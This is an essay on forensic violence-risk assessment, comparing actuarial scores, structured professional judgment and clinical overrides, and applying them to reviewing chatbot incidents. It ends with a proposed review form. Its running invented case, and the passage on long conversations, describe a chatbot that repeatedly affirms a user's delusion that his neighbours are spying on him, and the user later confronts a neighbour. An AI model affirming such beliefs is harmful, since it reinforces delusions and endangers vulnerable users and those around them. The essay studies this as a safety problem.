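> This man talked to the chatbot every night for three weeks, and it repeatedly agreed that his neighbours were spying on him. We do not know whether he already believed this. The conversations probably cut into his sleep. Lack of sleep and cannabis may both have made him more suspicious, which would have given him more to discuss the next night. We think this cycle explains the confrontation better than any single factor. We would change our minds if his family told us he had confronted neighbours before, and we would give cannabis more weight if he had only just started using it. His stay in hospital has interrupted the cycle. Further harm is most likely if he goes home, sleeps badly and returns to the same conversation, where he can still read the chatbot's earlier agreement.

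The scenarios follow from this explanation. In one, the man resumes the conversations after his discharge and confronts the same neighbour, perhaps with a weapon. In another, he gives up the chatbot but keeps the belief, and becomes too frightened to leave his flat. In a third, the chatbot goes on affirming similar beliefs for other users.

Each scenario needs different measures. The provider could prevent the chatbot from continuing the old conversation, make it respond differently when he mentions the neighbours, and direct him to human help. The third scenario would require a change to the model or its safeguards. A forensic clinician could also arrange treatment or speak to the man's family, but a reviewer at a company usually can't, and may not learn when he leaves hospital.

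The reviewer might give the case a high priority and rate the risk of serious physical harm as moderate, because nobody has established what happened between the two men. The risk of imminent harm would be low while the man is in hospital, and the reviewer would need to rate it again at discharge. His score of 5 on the equal-weight checklist would be the same at discharge.

The formulation is more useful than the number 5, but it may be wrong. It reads well partly because it describes a mechanism that nobody has observed. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) suggests that statistical predictions often match or beat expert ones because people tend to find a story in whatever data they meet. The sentences about what would change the reviewer's mind offer some protection against this, since a colleague can check those facts.

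### Facts that no rule contains

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for leaving room for judgment. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick to the formula, because the broken leg will keep him at home. The formula has no item for broken legs, which are too rare to have appeared in the data.

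Chatbot files could contain facts that a scoring instrument has no item for. A user with a low score might write that he has bought a knife and is standing outside his neighbour's door. A provider might also release a new feature, such as a memory that carries a delusion from one conversation into the next, before anyone has outcome data on it. Even Imrey and Dawid, who defend statistical methods against other criticisms, doubt that many people would insist on ignoring a physical incapacity or a brain lesion because an instrument has no item for it.

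Few facts, however, are as decisive as a broken leg. Suppose a reviewer departs from a rule's yes-or-no prediction in 100 of 1,000 files. In 20 of them, the reviewer has found a decisive fact and is right where the rule would have been wrong. In the other 80, the unusual detail has no bearing on the outcome. The rule would have been right in 70% of these, or 56, so the reviewer is right in only 24. Across all 100 files, the reviewer is right in 44 and the rule would have been right in 56. Even though the reviewer spotted every decisive fact, following the rule every time would have produced better results.

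Anecdotes won't show whether clinicians' successes outnumber their failures. Imrey and Dawid warn that cases in which a clinician outdid the statistics tend to come to light more often than the failures. The 32 losses would probably go unnoticed beside the 20 successes, which would make good training material.

SPJ limits the problem somewhat, because the assessor has to rate the ordinary factors before reaching a judgment and explain why the unusual fact is relevant. But the method doesn't restrict how often an assessor may find such a fact.

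### Preventing harm as well as predicting it

Guy contrasts two views of what risk assessment is for. The developers of the VRAG treat it as estimating the probability of violence. Hart defines it as characterising the risk and then planning how to reduce it. In his view, an accurate probability is of limited use to a clinician who has to decide what to do next.

Actuarial instruments rely heavily on facts that can't change, such as a person's age at the first offence. SPJ guides also include dynamic factors, such as current symptoms, which treatment might improve. Minoudis and colleagues cite three studies in which ratings of the HCR-20's clinical and risk management factors changed substantially over time, and the likelihood of violence rose and fell with the ratings. A scoring rule can include dynamic factors too, though.

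This argument applies well to chatbot incidents. Even if a table showed that 25% of users with a given score were later admitted to hospital, a provider would not know whether to shorten conversations, change the model's replies or contact somebody. In the invented case, the formulation identifies the old conversation as something to deal with before the man goes home.

A focus on prevention also makes the final judgment harder to test. Suppose assessors rate 100 people as high risk, and 40 of them would be violent without intervention. If good management halves that number, researchers will observe 20 violent people and may conclude that the assessors exaggerated the risk. But assessors who really did exaggerate could also claim that management had prevented the violence.

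So the best test is whether using the guide reduces harm, and researchers have rarely run it. Challinor and colleagues reviewed 206 papers on the HCR-20 from a June 2018 search. Of the 21 studies that used Version 3, 18 examined the presence ratings, 10 the final ratings, four the relevance ratings and one the formulation. None examined the scenarios or the management plans, the steps that most distinguish the guide from a score. Most studies of either version added up the items, against the manual's advice. Challinor and colleagues conclude that this research mainly supports using the HCR-20 as an actuarial tool.

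Only one of the 206 papers tested whether the HCR-20 reduced violence. Belfrage, Fransson and Strand (2004) introduced it on a wing of a maximum-security prison with 47 residents, trained the staff and had teams draw up management plans. Violent incidents fell from an average of 14 a year to five. The drop is large, but the study had no comparison wing, so extra training and attention might have reduced violence without the HCR-20. Challinor and colleagues also mention a randomised trial by Abderhalden and colleagues (2008), which is a stronger design, but it tested a six-item actuarial checklist.

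### Group statistics and single cases

In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke made a more radical objection to actuarial instruments, arguing that the instruments might be informative about groups but were nearly useless for individuals. If they were right, a reviewer would have a strong reason to prefer judgment, whatever accuracy studies found.

Their argument relied on confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. They used a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If p is the share of people in the sample who reoffended, n is the number of people and z is 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

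(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In the fifth of the VRAG's nine categories, 41 of 116 people reoffended, or 35%. With n = 116, the formula gives an interval of 27% to 44% for the group. Hart, Michie and Cooke then set n to 1 to represent a single person, kept the rate at 35%, and got an interval of 3% to 91%. They found similarly wide intervals in every category and called the results for individuals "virtually meaningless".

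Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, answered that the formula means nothing when 1 replaces n, because the 35% came from a sample of 116. Imrey and Dawid explain that a sample of one person in which 35% reoffended would have to contain 0.35 of a reoffender, whereas in a real sample of one, p is either 0 or 1. For those values, the formula gives intervals of 0% to 79% and 21% to 100%. If the person's true risk is 20%, only the first interval includes it, and that interval arises only when the person doesn't reoffend, so the supposed 95% interval includes the true risk just 80% of the time.

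Imrey and Dawid also show that no better formula could fix the argument. They distinguish a person's individual risk, which would reflect everything unique about him, from an individualised risk, which is the average for people who share certain features with him. Actuarial instruments estimate only the second. If 60% of a population reoffends, everybody may have a 60% risk, or 60% of people may be certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to. In either case, if researchers pick two people at random, the probability is 0.36 that both reoffend, 0.48 that only one does and 0.16 that neither does. Following more people doesn't help if the researchers observe each person's outcome only once. The data contain no information about how individual risks vary within a group, so nobody can calculate an interval for them.

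Cooke and Michie later tried a formula from linear regression, but it assumes a continuous outcome, such as height, whereas a person either reoffends or doesn't. Hart and Cooke (2013) used a valid method on 90 sex offenders, 16 of whom reoffended. Imrey and Dawid point out that the intervals in that study described groups of people with the same score, and were wide because the sample was small. A sample of 100,000 people, 13% of whom reoffended, would give an interval from 12.8% to 13.2%.

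Mossman's *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (2015) uses an invented game to show why group data can guide a decision about one case. Nine jars of pennies stand for the nine VRAG categories, and pennies from the Denver mint stand for reoffenders. Of 111 draws from the fourth jar, about 17% have produced a Denver penny. If a ticket pays $1 when the next penny comes from Denver, a player who knows nothing else should value it at about 17 cents. The next penny will either be from Denver or not, but a player who ignored the 17% because it describes a group would overpay for tickets or miss bargains.

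The mathematics supports Imrey, Dawid, Mossman and Sellke. It also gives SPJ no advantage, because a clinician can't supply a narrow interval for an individual's risk either. Imrey and Dawid remark that anyone who considers narrow intervals essential would have to abandon every kind of risk assessment. Clinicians do usually know more about a person than his score, and a supporter of SPJ can still make that point, but it is the broken-leg argument again, which the confidence intervals don't strengthen.

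Other doubts about group figures remain. The VRAG's highest category contained only nine people in the original sample. All nine reoffended, but the interval for the group runs from 70% to 100%. A figure from one population may not fit another, and two instruments can put the same person in different groups. Hart, Michie and Cooke also had reason to worry about the consequences of error because, as they stress in *Authors' reply* (2007), people use these instruments to make life-and-death decisions about individuals.

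Courts have sometimes distrusted group data too, and this hasn't always helped defendants. Heilbrun and colleagues describe *Lawlor v. Commonwealth* (2013), in which a man sentenced to death in Virginia appealed. His psychologist had wanted to testify that men with his record and background were very unlikely to be violent in prison. The state's Supreme Court upheld the decision to exclude parts of this testimony, which it called "statistical speculation" because it wasn't specific to the defendant.

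### What the final judgment adds

If assessors used their freedom well, their summary ratings should predict violence better than the sum of the items they rated. If the sum predicts better, an organisation could keep the list of factors and drop the overall judgment.

Studies differ on whether summary ratings or total scores predict better. Chevalier cites one in which the HCR-20's summary ratings had an AUC of 0.86 and its total scores only 0.59. In another, of a guide for adolescents, both had an AUC of 0.64. In a meta-analysis of tools for sexual violence, the standardised gap between reoffenders and others was 0.66 for the SVR-20's total score and 0.46 for its summary rating.

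For her dissertation, Chevalier collected 69 samples totaling 10,871 people. She suspected that researchers might report whether judgment added anything only when it did, so she also asked them for unpublished results. The average AUC did not differ meaningfully between summary ratings (0.701) and total scores (0.698). The difference was statistically significant in only eight samples. Chance alone would produce three or four such results at the usual 5% threshold, although small samples could also have hidden some real differences.

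She then put both measures into the same statistical model and found that the summary rating did add something to the total score, with an odds ratio of 1.96. This means that among people with the same total, a higher summary rating went with roughly twice the odds of the outcome. For example, if 20% of the people with a certain total and a moderate rating were violent, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Doubling the odds to 0.49 for those with the same total and a high rating gives a probability of about 33%. (This assumes that the ratio applies to one step on the scale.)

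These results are compatible because two measures can be equally accurate overall and still make different mistakes, in which case each may add something to the other. Chevalier's finding is the best evidence that assessors notice something useful that the total doesn't capture. It doesn't show that they noticed broken-leg cases, since they may have given more weight to the factors that deserved it. It also compared judgment with an unweighted total, which the guides' developers never meant anyone to use, so it doesn't show whether judgment would add as much to an instrument with fitted weights.

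Vargen, Jackson and Hart (2020) compared the RSVP directly with two actuarial tools, the Static-99R and the SORAG. Research assistants used all three to rate the files of 100 men who had completed a treatment programme for sex offenders, and the researchers checked official records ten years after the treatment. The RSVP predicted new sexual violence about as well as the actuarial tools did. Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *When Assessing Sexual Violence, Guided Clinical Decision Making Can Outperform Algorithms*, therefore overstates the result in its title. The RSVP's summary ratings and total scores were about equally accurate.

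The study is small, and Hart helped to write the RSVP. The study may also understate the value of judgment, because the assistants worked only from files, without interviews. Still, most incident reviewers are in the same position. The researchers defend the absence of a cut-off score by pointing out that a man with few risk factors may still pose a high risk, but their results don't show that the assistants could identify such men.

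### Judgment and the course of a conversation

Reviewers of chatbot cases can often read how the problem developed, which may give expert judgment an opportunity that prison files do not. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that the risk to a user's mental health often builds up over a long exchange rather than appearing in one dangerous message. A user may sleep less, withdraw from other people and become more certain of a belief even though no single reply looks unsafe. They criticise safety tests that score only the last message or stop after about five turns, when harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

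A formulation suits this kind of material because it can describe a sequence. In the invented case, the reviewer would want to know whether the man went from asking if his neighbours were spying to asking what to do about it. The equal-weight checklist gives one point for repeated affirmation whether or not he did.

But the argument is for studying the whole conversation, which a reviewer can also do with numbers. Morrin and colleagues themselves recommend scoring each turn and estimating how many turns pass before the first sign of high risk. They describe a test called Psychosis-bench, in which a language model rates a chatbot's replies across 12 turns, from 0 to 2, for how far they confirm a delusion. A rise from 0 to 2 records a trajectory without a formulation.

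Their other warning, which applies to both methods, is that two users can write similar things in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. A reviewer with only a transcript therefore lacks much of what an HCR-20 assessor would learn from an interview. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking users how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against the belief and how strong their urge to continue is, and then following up on their sleep and behaviour.

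No validated SPJ guide for harm to chatbot users appears to exist. Neither SIM-VAIL nor Psychosis-bench guides a reviewer through a real person's case, and OpenAI hasn't published the criteria for its own reviews. Somebody could draft a guide now, since the first version doesn't require a new follow-up study. But its factors would currently come largely from case reports and press accounts, which can't show how often the same factors occur in users who come to no harm. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases, and that consenting patients donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records. This data would help a guide's developers choose its factors. With enough unharmed users for comparison, researchers could also use it to build an actuarial instrument.

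## The case for combining scores and judgment

Chevalier found that summary ratings are about as accurate as total scores and add information not in the scores, which is a reason to use both. An organisation can combine them in at least three ways.

With an override, the score determines the category unless a reviewer steps in. If the man who confronted his neighbour has a score that puts him in the middle of the queue, he stays there until a reviewer who knows that he goes home tomorrow moves him to the top. With a displayed score, the reviewer sees the number while reading the file, then gives her own rating and decides how much weight to give the score. With a delayed judgment, she rates every item separately before forming an overall view. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two professors, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, call their version the mediating assessments protocol.

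Most of the forensic evidence concerns overrides.

### How overrides have performed

In *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (2007), Hanson and Morton-Bourgon pooled 79 studies but left out scores that clinicians had adjusted, because too little research existed on them. Their 2009 update included three studies of adjusted scores. Helmus (2021) reports in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism* that accuracy fell in all three when clinicians could adjust the result for whatever they thought important in the case.

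*Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) reports a much larger test, covering 26,150 Canadian offenders scored on the LS/CMI, a widely used actuarial inventory. Assessors raised the risk level for 14.9% of the offenders and lowered it for 1.6%. They changed the level for 35% of people convicted of sex crimes and 15% of the others. The adjusted levels predicted general, violent and sexual reoffending less well than the original ones, and the loss was greater for sex offenders. Wormith and colleagues also found that characteristics unrelated to risk had influenced the adjustments.

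*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) reviews the studies that followed and adds the largest of them, on people under federal supervision in the United States. Schmidt and colleagues (2016) studied young offenders in Canada, as did Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023) in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*. McCafferty (2015) studied young offenders in Ohio. Guay and Parent (2018) studied Canadian adults whose assessors had been trained on the research about overrides and asked to use them sparingly.

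| Study | People | Share with an override | Direction | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues | 26,150 | 16.5% | Mostly up | Worse |
| McCafferty | 11,008 | 7% | Not reported | Slightly worse, not statistically significant |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 388 | 74% for sex offences, 42% for others | All up | Worse |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5% | 144 down, 93 up | Worse among those with an override |
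| Cohen and colleagues | 259,571 | 10.6% | Nearly all up | Worse among those with an override |
| Parent and colleagues | 597 | 32.5% | Mostly up | No improvement |

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight instruments. Where researchers analysed people with overrides separately, the average AUC fell from 0.67 before the override to 0.59 after it. Even MHS, which publishes the LS/CMI, accepts on its page *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* that discretion lowers the accuracy of such tools.

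In the federal study, probation officers scored people on 15 items, and the total, from 0 to 18, put each person in one of four risk levels. Cohen and colleagues then checked for new arrests over the next 24 months. Among the 27,480 people whose level an officer had changed, the AUC was 0.67 for the original levels and 0.56 for the changed ones.

Officers made nearly half of these changes under a policy that let them put sex offenders in the highest level whatever their score, and they put 93% of the group there. The AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51. This was almost inevitable, because when nearly everyone has the same level, nearly every pair of people is a tie, which the AUC counts as half. A chatbot company would have the same problem if it gave top priority to every file that mentioned suicide, since its staff would no longer know which of those files to open first.

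Officers could also change a level at their discretion if they justified the change and a supervisor approved it. These changes did less damage (0.67 to 0.63). Still, only 7.6% of the 5,169 people placed at the low/moderate level by a discretionary change had a new arrest, compared with 20.6% of the 4,426 people in the discretionary group whom the score had originally put at that level. The people whom officers had moved up from "low" mostly continued to behave like low-risk people.

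Substance abuse was the most common reason for a discretionary change, at 25%, followed by mental health problems at 14%. Cohen and colleagues point out that the instrument already has items for some of the common reasons. An incident reviewer could easily make the same mistake of counting a factor twice, for example by moving the man up the queue because he uses cannabis when cannabis is already on the checklist.

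Helmus suggests that evaluators may give new information too much weight even when it is relevant, because most of it overlaps with items they have already scored. Evaluators also disagree about when to override a score. She cites a study by Hanson and colleagues (2007) in which the ICC for override decisions was 0.15. Overrides that depend so heavily on the evaluator are unlikely to predict much.

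### Whether overrides serve other aims

A defender can reply that overrides serve purposes besides prediction. A supervisor might tolerate a 3% chance of theft but not a 3% chance of rape, and an AUC for arrests of any kind doesn't reflect that difference. The federal policy on sex offenders rested partly on such concerns and partly on doubts about whether a general instrument could predict sexual offences.

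If the overrides were meant to identify the people who would commit graver crimes, the evidence suggests they did not work. Wormith and colleagues measured sexual reoffending separately and still found that overrides reduced accuracy. In Schmidt's study of young offenders, overrides reduced accuracy most for sexual reoffending. If the aim was to be more cautious about graver crimes in general, no study of accuracy can show that it was mistaken. But that caution doesn't require changing the risk level, because an organisation can act on a low risk of a terrible harm and record that as its reason. Helmus similarly argues that forensic evaluators should use professional judgment sparingly and keep it separate from the actuarial result.

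Another possible defence is that overrides bring closer supervision, which prevents the crimes that officers foresaw. Cohen and colleagues reject this because the overall rate of new arrests was 15.0% under both the original and the changed levels. That is a poor argument, since both figures are for the same 27,480 people and would have matched whether or not supervision worked. Better evidence comes from an earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016), in which people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original level. Supervision could explain this only if it had cancelled the extra risk almost exactly, so it's simpler to suppose that there was little extra risk to begin with.

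Strict rules help by keeping most files free of overrides, but they haven't made the remaining overrides accurate. Guay and Parent's assessors had a guideline of overriding no more than 5% of cases and came close, at 6.5%. They also lowered levels more often than they raised them, so training may curb the habit of erring upward. Even so, prediction got worse among the 237 people whose levels they changed. The federal system required written reasons and a second signature, and its discretionary overrides also made prediction worse.

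Downward overrides may be an exception. Helmus reads the results of Wormith and colleagues as preliminary evidence that lowering a level can have merit, though there were too few cases to be sure. Guay and Parent also found that upward and downward changes had different results. Requiring approval for changes in both directions would be safer than requiring it only when a reviewer wants to lower a priority. A company would probably prefer the second rule because a missed suicide is so much worse than an unnecessary review, but if staff can read only 50 files tonight, moving one file into the 50 moves another out, and that user may be in more danger.

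### Delaying the overall judgment

Displaying a score alongside other information avoids the awkwardness of overruling a number, but the closest forensic test of this approach had poor results. Helmus describes a study by Duwe and Rocque (2018) of 441 people released from Minnesota prisons. A committee that included the prison warden, a police representative, a treatment specialist and a victim services professional considered actuarial scores and other information, then agreed on a risk level. The score from the state's own instrument was strongly related to new arrests for sexual offences, while the committee's risk level had little or no relationship with them.

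The mediating assessments protocol has a different origin, in Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in 1956. The army's interviewers gave recruits overall ratings that predicted their later performance poorly. Kahneman had the interviewers score six traits instead, such as punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive rating from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by Lovallo and his co-authors, describes this work without giving the figures.

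They apply the lesson to business decisions such as whether to buy another company. The decision-makers choose a few attributes in advance, then rate each one using only the evidence relevant to it, without yet considering how much it matters. They discuss the decision as a whole only after all the ratings are displayed, unless a fact such as accounting fraud settles it early. The ratings have no fixed weights, so the final decision is still a judgment. Kahneman described the purpose as "basically to delay intuition" in an interview that the NZ Herald reported.

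SPJ also puts the overall judgment last. But one assessor may rate every factor after reading the whole file, so an early impression can influence all the ratings. The protocol is designed to prevent this by keeping the assessments separate. A venture capital firm that adopted it bans summary narratives until the ratings are complete. The firm also rates company founders by comparing them with founders it already knows, instead of grading them A, B or C. Incident reviewers could likewise rate severity by comparing each incident with a set of past cases.

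There is little evidence for the protocol itself. People at the firm told Lovallo and his co-authors that it saved time and had led to several better investments, but any measurable effect would take years to appear.

The army result seems to conflict with the research on overrides, because a late judgment improved prediction in the army but made it worse in the override studies. One difference is that an override replaces the score, whereas the interviewer's intuition was combined with it. The formula for equal weights shows why that could matter. Suppose a checklist total and a reviewer's judgment each correlate 0.3 with later harm and 0.5 with each other. If they are put on the same scale and added, the sum correlates 0.6 / √3, or 0.35, with later harm. If the reviewer has seen the total and follows it so closely that the two correlate at 0.9, the result is only 0.31. So it's better for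 her to commit to a judgment before she sees the total. Her judgment also has to predict harm reasonably well. If it correlates only 0.1 with later harm, and still 0.5 with the total, adding it lowers the correlation from 0.3 to 0.23.

However, the protocol ends with a discussion and a vote rather than a sum of the ratings. The army result therefore supports rating the attributes first more clearly than it supports the free judgment at the end.

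### Having a language model fill in the items

Chatbot files can be very long, so an obvious way to divide the work is to have a language model rate the items and a person make the final judgment.

Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025), in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, tried the first half of this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They used the TRAP-18, an SPJ guide to terrorist violence by people acting alone. Its items are eight warning behaviours, such as fixation and direct threats, and ten longer-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance. The researchers gave the model a 2,430-word guide to the items and a disguised account of a real man with severe paranoid psychosis. Two trained people coded the same account in 3 hours and 2.5 hours, and the model took less than two minutes.

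The model, the senior psychologist and the other human coder agreed on every warning behaviour. On the ten characteristics, the model matched the senior psychologist on eight (kappa 0.62), as did the other coder (0.58), but the model and the other coder agreed on only six (0.23). With a single case and so few items, changing one answer changes kappa a lot.

The repeat runs are more informative. Acklin and colleagues gave the model the same material five times, on a setting meant to make its output consistent. Three of the five runs departed from the human coders on one warning behaviour each, and on a different one each time, so the perfect agreement owed something to luck. On two of the characteristics the problem was the opposite. All five runs marked them as present, and both people had marked them as absent. A company that only checked whether its model gave the same answer twice would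 have missed this. (One of the two items is "failure to affiliate" with a group, whose double negative may have confused the model.)

The study has other weaknesses. The senior psychologist, whose ratings served as the standard, had conceived the project, and another co-author owns the TRAP-18 and earns income from it. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so the study is weak evidence of how often a current one would make such mistakes. Published tests of newer models on SPJ guides appear scarce. *Large Language Models in Forensic Analysis* (Abreu Filho, 2026) offers a framework for using a model as a decision aid, with illustrative demonstrations but no trial on real assessments. One easily adopted idea from it is a map that links each of the model's claims to the evidence for it, so that a reader can find and count the unsupported ones.

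Dawes found that people are bad at combining ratings into an overall judgment, which is a reason to hesitate about having the model rate the items and a person combine them. It is also an argument for keeping a mechanical total as a check on the person's final judgment.

Acklin and colleagues recommend that a person code the case before comparing the results with the model's. This guards against copying the model's ratings but saves no time. A company with thousands of files could have people code a random tenth of them without seeing the model's ratings, and start from the model's draft for the rest.

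### A review form for chatbot incidents

The form below is an untested design based on this evidence. It starts with a question about immediate danger. If a user has described a plan to hurt himself or somebody else, the reviewer acts at once and finishes the form later. Helmus makes a similar exception for an offender who tells the evaluator that he plans to reoffend.

In other cases, a language model drafts the item ratings and attaches the passage that supports each one. The reviewer checks the ratings against written anchors. The last column shows the ratings for the man who confronted his neighbour.

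| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirmed a suspicious belief | Never | In one conversation | In several conversations | 2 |
| Lost sleep | No sign | One or two bad nights | A week or more | 2 |
| Cannabis or other drugs | No sign | Occasional use | Use on most days | 1 or 2 |
| Acted on the belief | No | Watched the person or made preparations | Confronted the person | 2 |
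| Says he will act again | No | In general terms | With a time, place or method | 0 |

The reviewer then fills in the remaining fields in order, and sees the total only when she reaches the priority field.

| Field | What the reviewer records | Entry for the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Severity so far | 1 to 5, by comparison with past cases; 4 is a hospital admission or serious injury | 4 |
| Chatbot's contribution | Unlikely, possible, probable or cannot tell, and the fact most likely to change the answer | Possible; his family may know whether he suspected the neighbours earlier |
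| Future risk | A named harm, a period, and low, moderate or high | Another confrontation in the next seven days: low while he is in hospital |
| Written reason | A few sentences that connect the items to the three answers | He acted on a belief that the chatbot kept affirming. Hospital has interrupted the conversations, but he can return to them. |
| Priority | The level that the total gives, and the level the reviewer chooses | Total of 7 or 8 out of 10: high. Chosen: medium, with a new review in seven days |
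| Override log | Direction, the new fact, a second reviewer's decision, and what happened within 90 days | Down; he is in hospital; second reviewer agrees; outcome not yet known |

Severity and contribution are recorded separately so that a shocking case isn't automatically classified as high-risk. The total score affects only the case's priority. A reviewer can change the priority but not the total, and must log a reason that isn't already on the list of items. His hospital stay qualifies as a reason, but his cannabis use would not. People agree poorly about overrides, so the second reviewer decides before seeing the first one's choice. The priority cut-offs are arbitrary until there is outcome data to base them on.

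After logging a few hundred overrides, a company could repeat Cohen and colleagues' comparison, counting upward and downward changes separately. It would also have to record what staff did for each user, since a successful intervention would make an upward override look like a false alarm. If users whom reviewers moved up for a given reason came to harm no more often than others with the same total score and the same help, the company could stop accepting that reason.

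## Which method predicts future harm better

The review form uses both a total and a reviewer's judgment, so it matters how well each predicts. Forensic researchers have good evidence that structured tools predict better than an expert's unaided opinion. Most reviews find little difference between structured professional judgment (SPJ) guides and actuarial instruments, although many of the underlying studies turned the guides' ratings into scores before testing them.

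### Tools compared with unaided judgment

Until recently, the evidence against unaided judgment was weaker than its reputation suggested. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) found nine systematic reviews that had compared structured and unstructured predictions and concluded that structure was better. But none compared tools with unstructured judgment directly, so the clinicians using unstructured judgment may have faced harder cases. Two-thirds of the 46 underlying studies of unstructured judgment dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. In many, the researchers hadn't recorded a prediction and instead treated a decision to release or detain someone as one, although a board can have other reasons for detaining a person.

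The same group made the missing comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 169 effect sizes from 31 studies that had each tested both methods. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending more accurately than unstructured judgments did. This advantage held across populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome, and after the researchers allowed for flaws in the studies.

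An older review suggests that the gap may be modest. *Assessing the Utility of Risk Assessment Tools and Personality Measures* (Campbell, French and Gendreau, 2007) pooled 88 studies of adult offenders and forensic patients. Unstructured judgments correlated 0.18 with later violent offending, compared with 0.22 for the HCR-20 and 0.32 for the VRAG. About 22% of the people studied reoffended violently. At that rate, and if scores follow bell curves of equal width, the correlations correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.62, 0.65 and 0.72. The figure for unstructured judgment comes from only four studies, which described the clinicians' methods vaguely, and some clinicians may have had known risk factors in mind. It is therefore poor evidence that unaided judgment predicts nearly as well as the HCR-20, though it doesn't suggest that the clinicians were guessing.

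In an experiment that Viljoen and colleagues describe, Dressel and Farid (2018) asked people recruited online to read descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend. The experimenters told them after each of their 50 predictions whether they had been right. Using only their own judgment, these laypeople did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in criminal justice. When Lin and colleagues (2020) ran a similar study without this feedback, the tools did significantly better than the people.

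Incident reviewers seldom learn what happened to a user after closing the file, so they have little chance to improve with practice. Recording outcomes after 90 days, as in the override log, would give them some feedback, though far later than Dressel and Farid's volunteers received theirs.

### SPJ guides compared with actuarial instruments

Campbell and colleagues found that the VRAG predicted violent reoffending better than the HCR-20, but most other reviews haven't found a difference. Guy gathered 113 reports on SPJ guides, and in the 44 samples that allowed a direct comparison with actuarial tools, neither type clearly predicted better. *The efficacy of violence prediction* (Yang, Wong and Coid, 2010) used only the 28 reports that had tested more than one tool, which makes it less likely that one tool looks better merely because researchers tried it on easier cases. The nine tools predicted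 violence about equally well, with moderate accuracy.

The most detailed of these reviews is *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (2012), by Fazel, Singh and colleagues, who obtained unpublished figures from other researchers for about 60% of the people covered. Ogonah and colleagues later focused on patients discharged from secure hospitals, and pooled only independent tests on more than 100 people. French's *What Works! A Meta-Analysis of General Risk Prediction Instruments* (2021) covered reoffending of any kind.

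| Review | Data | Outcome | Result | How SPJ entered the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 88 studies | Violent reoffending | Correlation of 0.32 for the VRAG, 0.22 for the HCR-20 | One figure for the HCR-20, not divided into totals and summary ratings |
| Guy | 113 reports | Violence and other antisocial behaviour | No clear winner | Totals and summary ratings; the ratings did best |
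| Fazel and colleagues | 73 samples, 24,847 people | Violent, sexual or any offending | Median AUC of 0.72 for violence tools; no difference between SPJ and actuarial | Low, moderate and high categories |
| Ogonah and colleagues | 50 studies, 10,460 people | Reoffending after discharge | AUC of 0.69 for violent reoffending with both the HCR-20 (Version 2) and the VRAG | One figure for the HCR-20, not divided |
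| French | 263 studies, over a million people | Any reoffending | SPJ and actuarial comparable | Assessments made through an SPJ process |

These reviews aren't independent, because they draw on many of the same studies. Palo Alto University also cites a review by Singh, Grann and Fazel (2011), which covered 68 studies and 25,980 people, as evidence that the two approaches are equal. But that review shares authors and much of its data with the 2012 review, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

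An AUC of around 0.7 is respectable but not impressive. Fazel and colleagues note that scores for predicting heart disease do similarly well, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.86 for the Framingham score and from 0.76 to 0.79 for the British QRISK score. They add that a wrong prediction of violence can deprive someone of their liberty, so it may be reasonable to demand more of a violence tool. The tools were better at identifying people who would be violent than at ruling out those who would not. They gave a moderate or high rating to 92% of the people who went on to be violent, but also to 64% of those who did not.

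The tools may predict equally well because they measure much the same things. Campbell and colleagues describe an experiment by Kroner, Mills and Reddon (2005), who randomly recombined the items of four instruments, including the VRAG, into four new ones. The new instruments predicted reoffending as well as the originals. If random selections of items work this well, carefully choosing and weighting each item can't add much, as Dawes would have expected.

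Ogonah and colleagues report something similar for the HCR-20. Its ten historical factors alone had an AUC of 0.72 for violent reoffending, compared with 0.69 for the full guide. The difference is well within the margin of error, but adding the clinical and risk management factors didn't visibly improve accuracy. Those factors could still help an assessor decide what to do for a patient, which an AUC doesn't measure.

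Two tools can be equally accurate on average and still disagree about individual people. Campbell and colleagues also cite Mills and Kroner (2006), who applied four instruments to the same offenders. The instruments gave similar results for most people, but where they disagreed strongly, their predictions were substantially less accurate. A reviewer whose own rating is far from the checklist total might therefore treat the case as uncertain, rather than assume that one of the two must be right.

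### Whether the studies tested judgment

When a researcher adds up the item ratings in an SPJ guide, the guide becomes a score with equal weights. If that score predicts as well as the VRAG, the result supports the guide's list of factors and Dawes's argument that fitted weights are often unnecessary. The comparison tests the judgment used to rate each item, but not the evaluator's overall judgment of risk.

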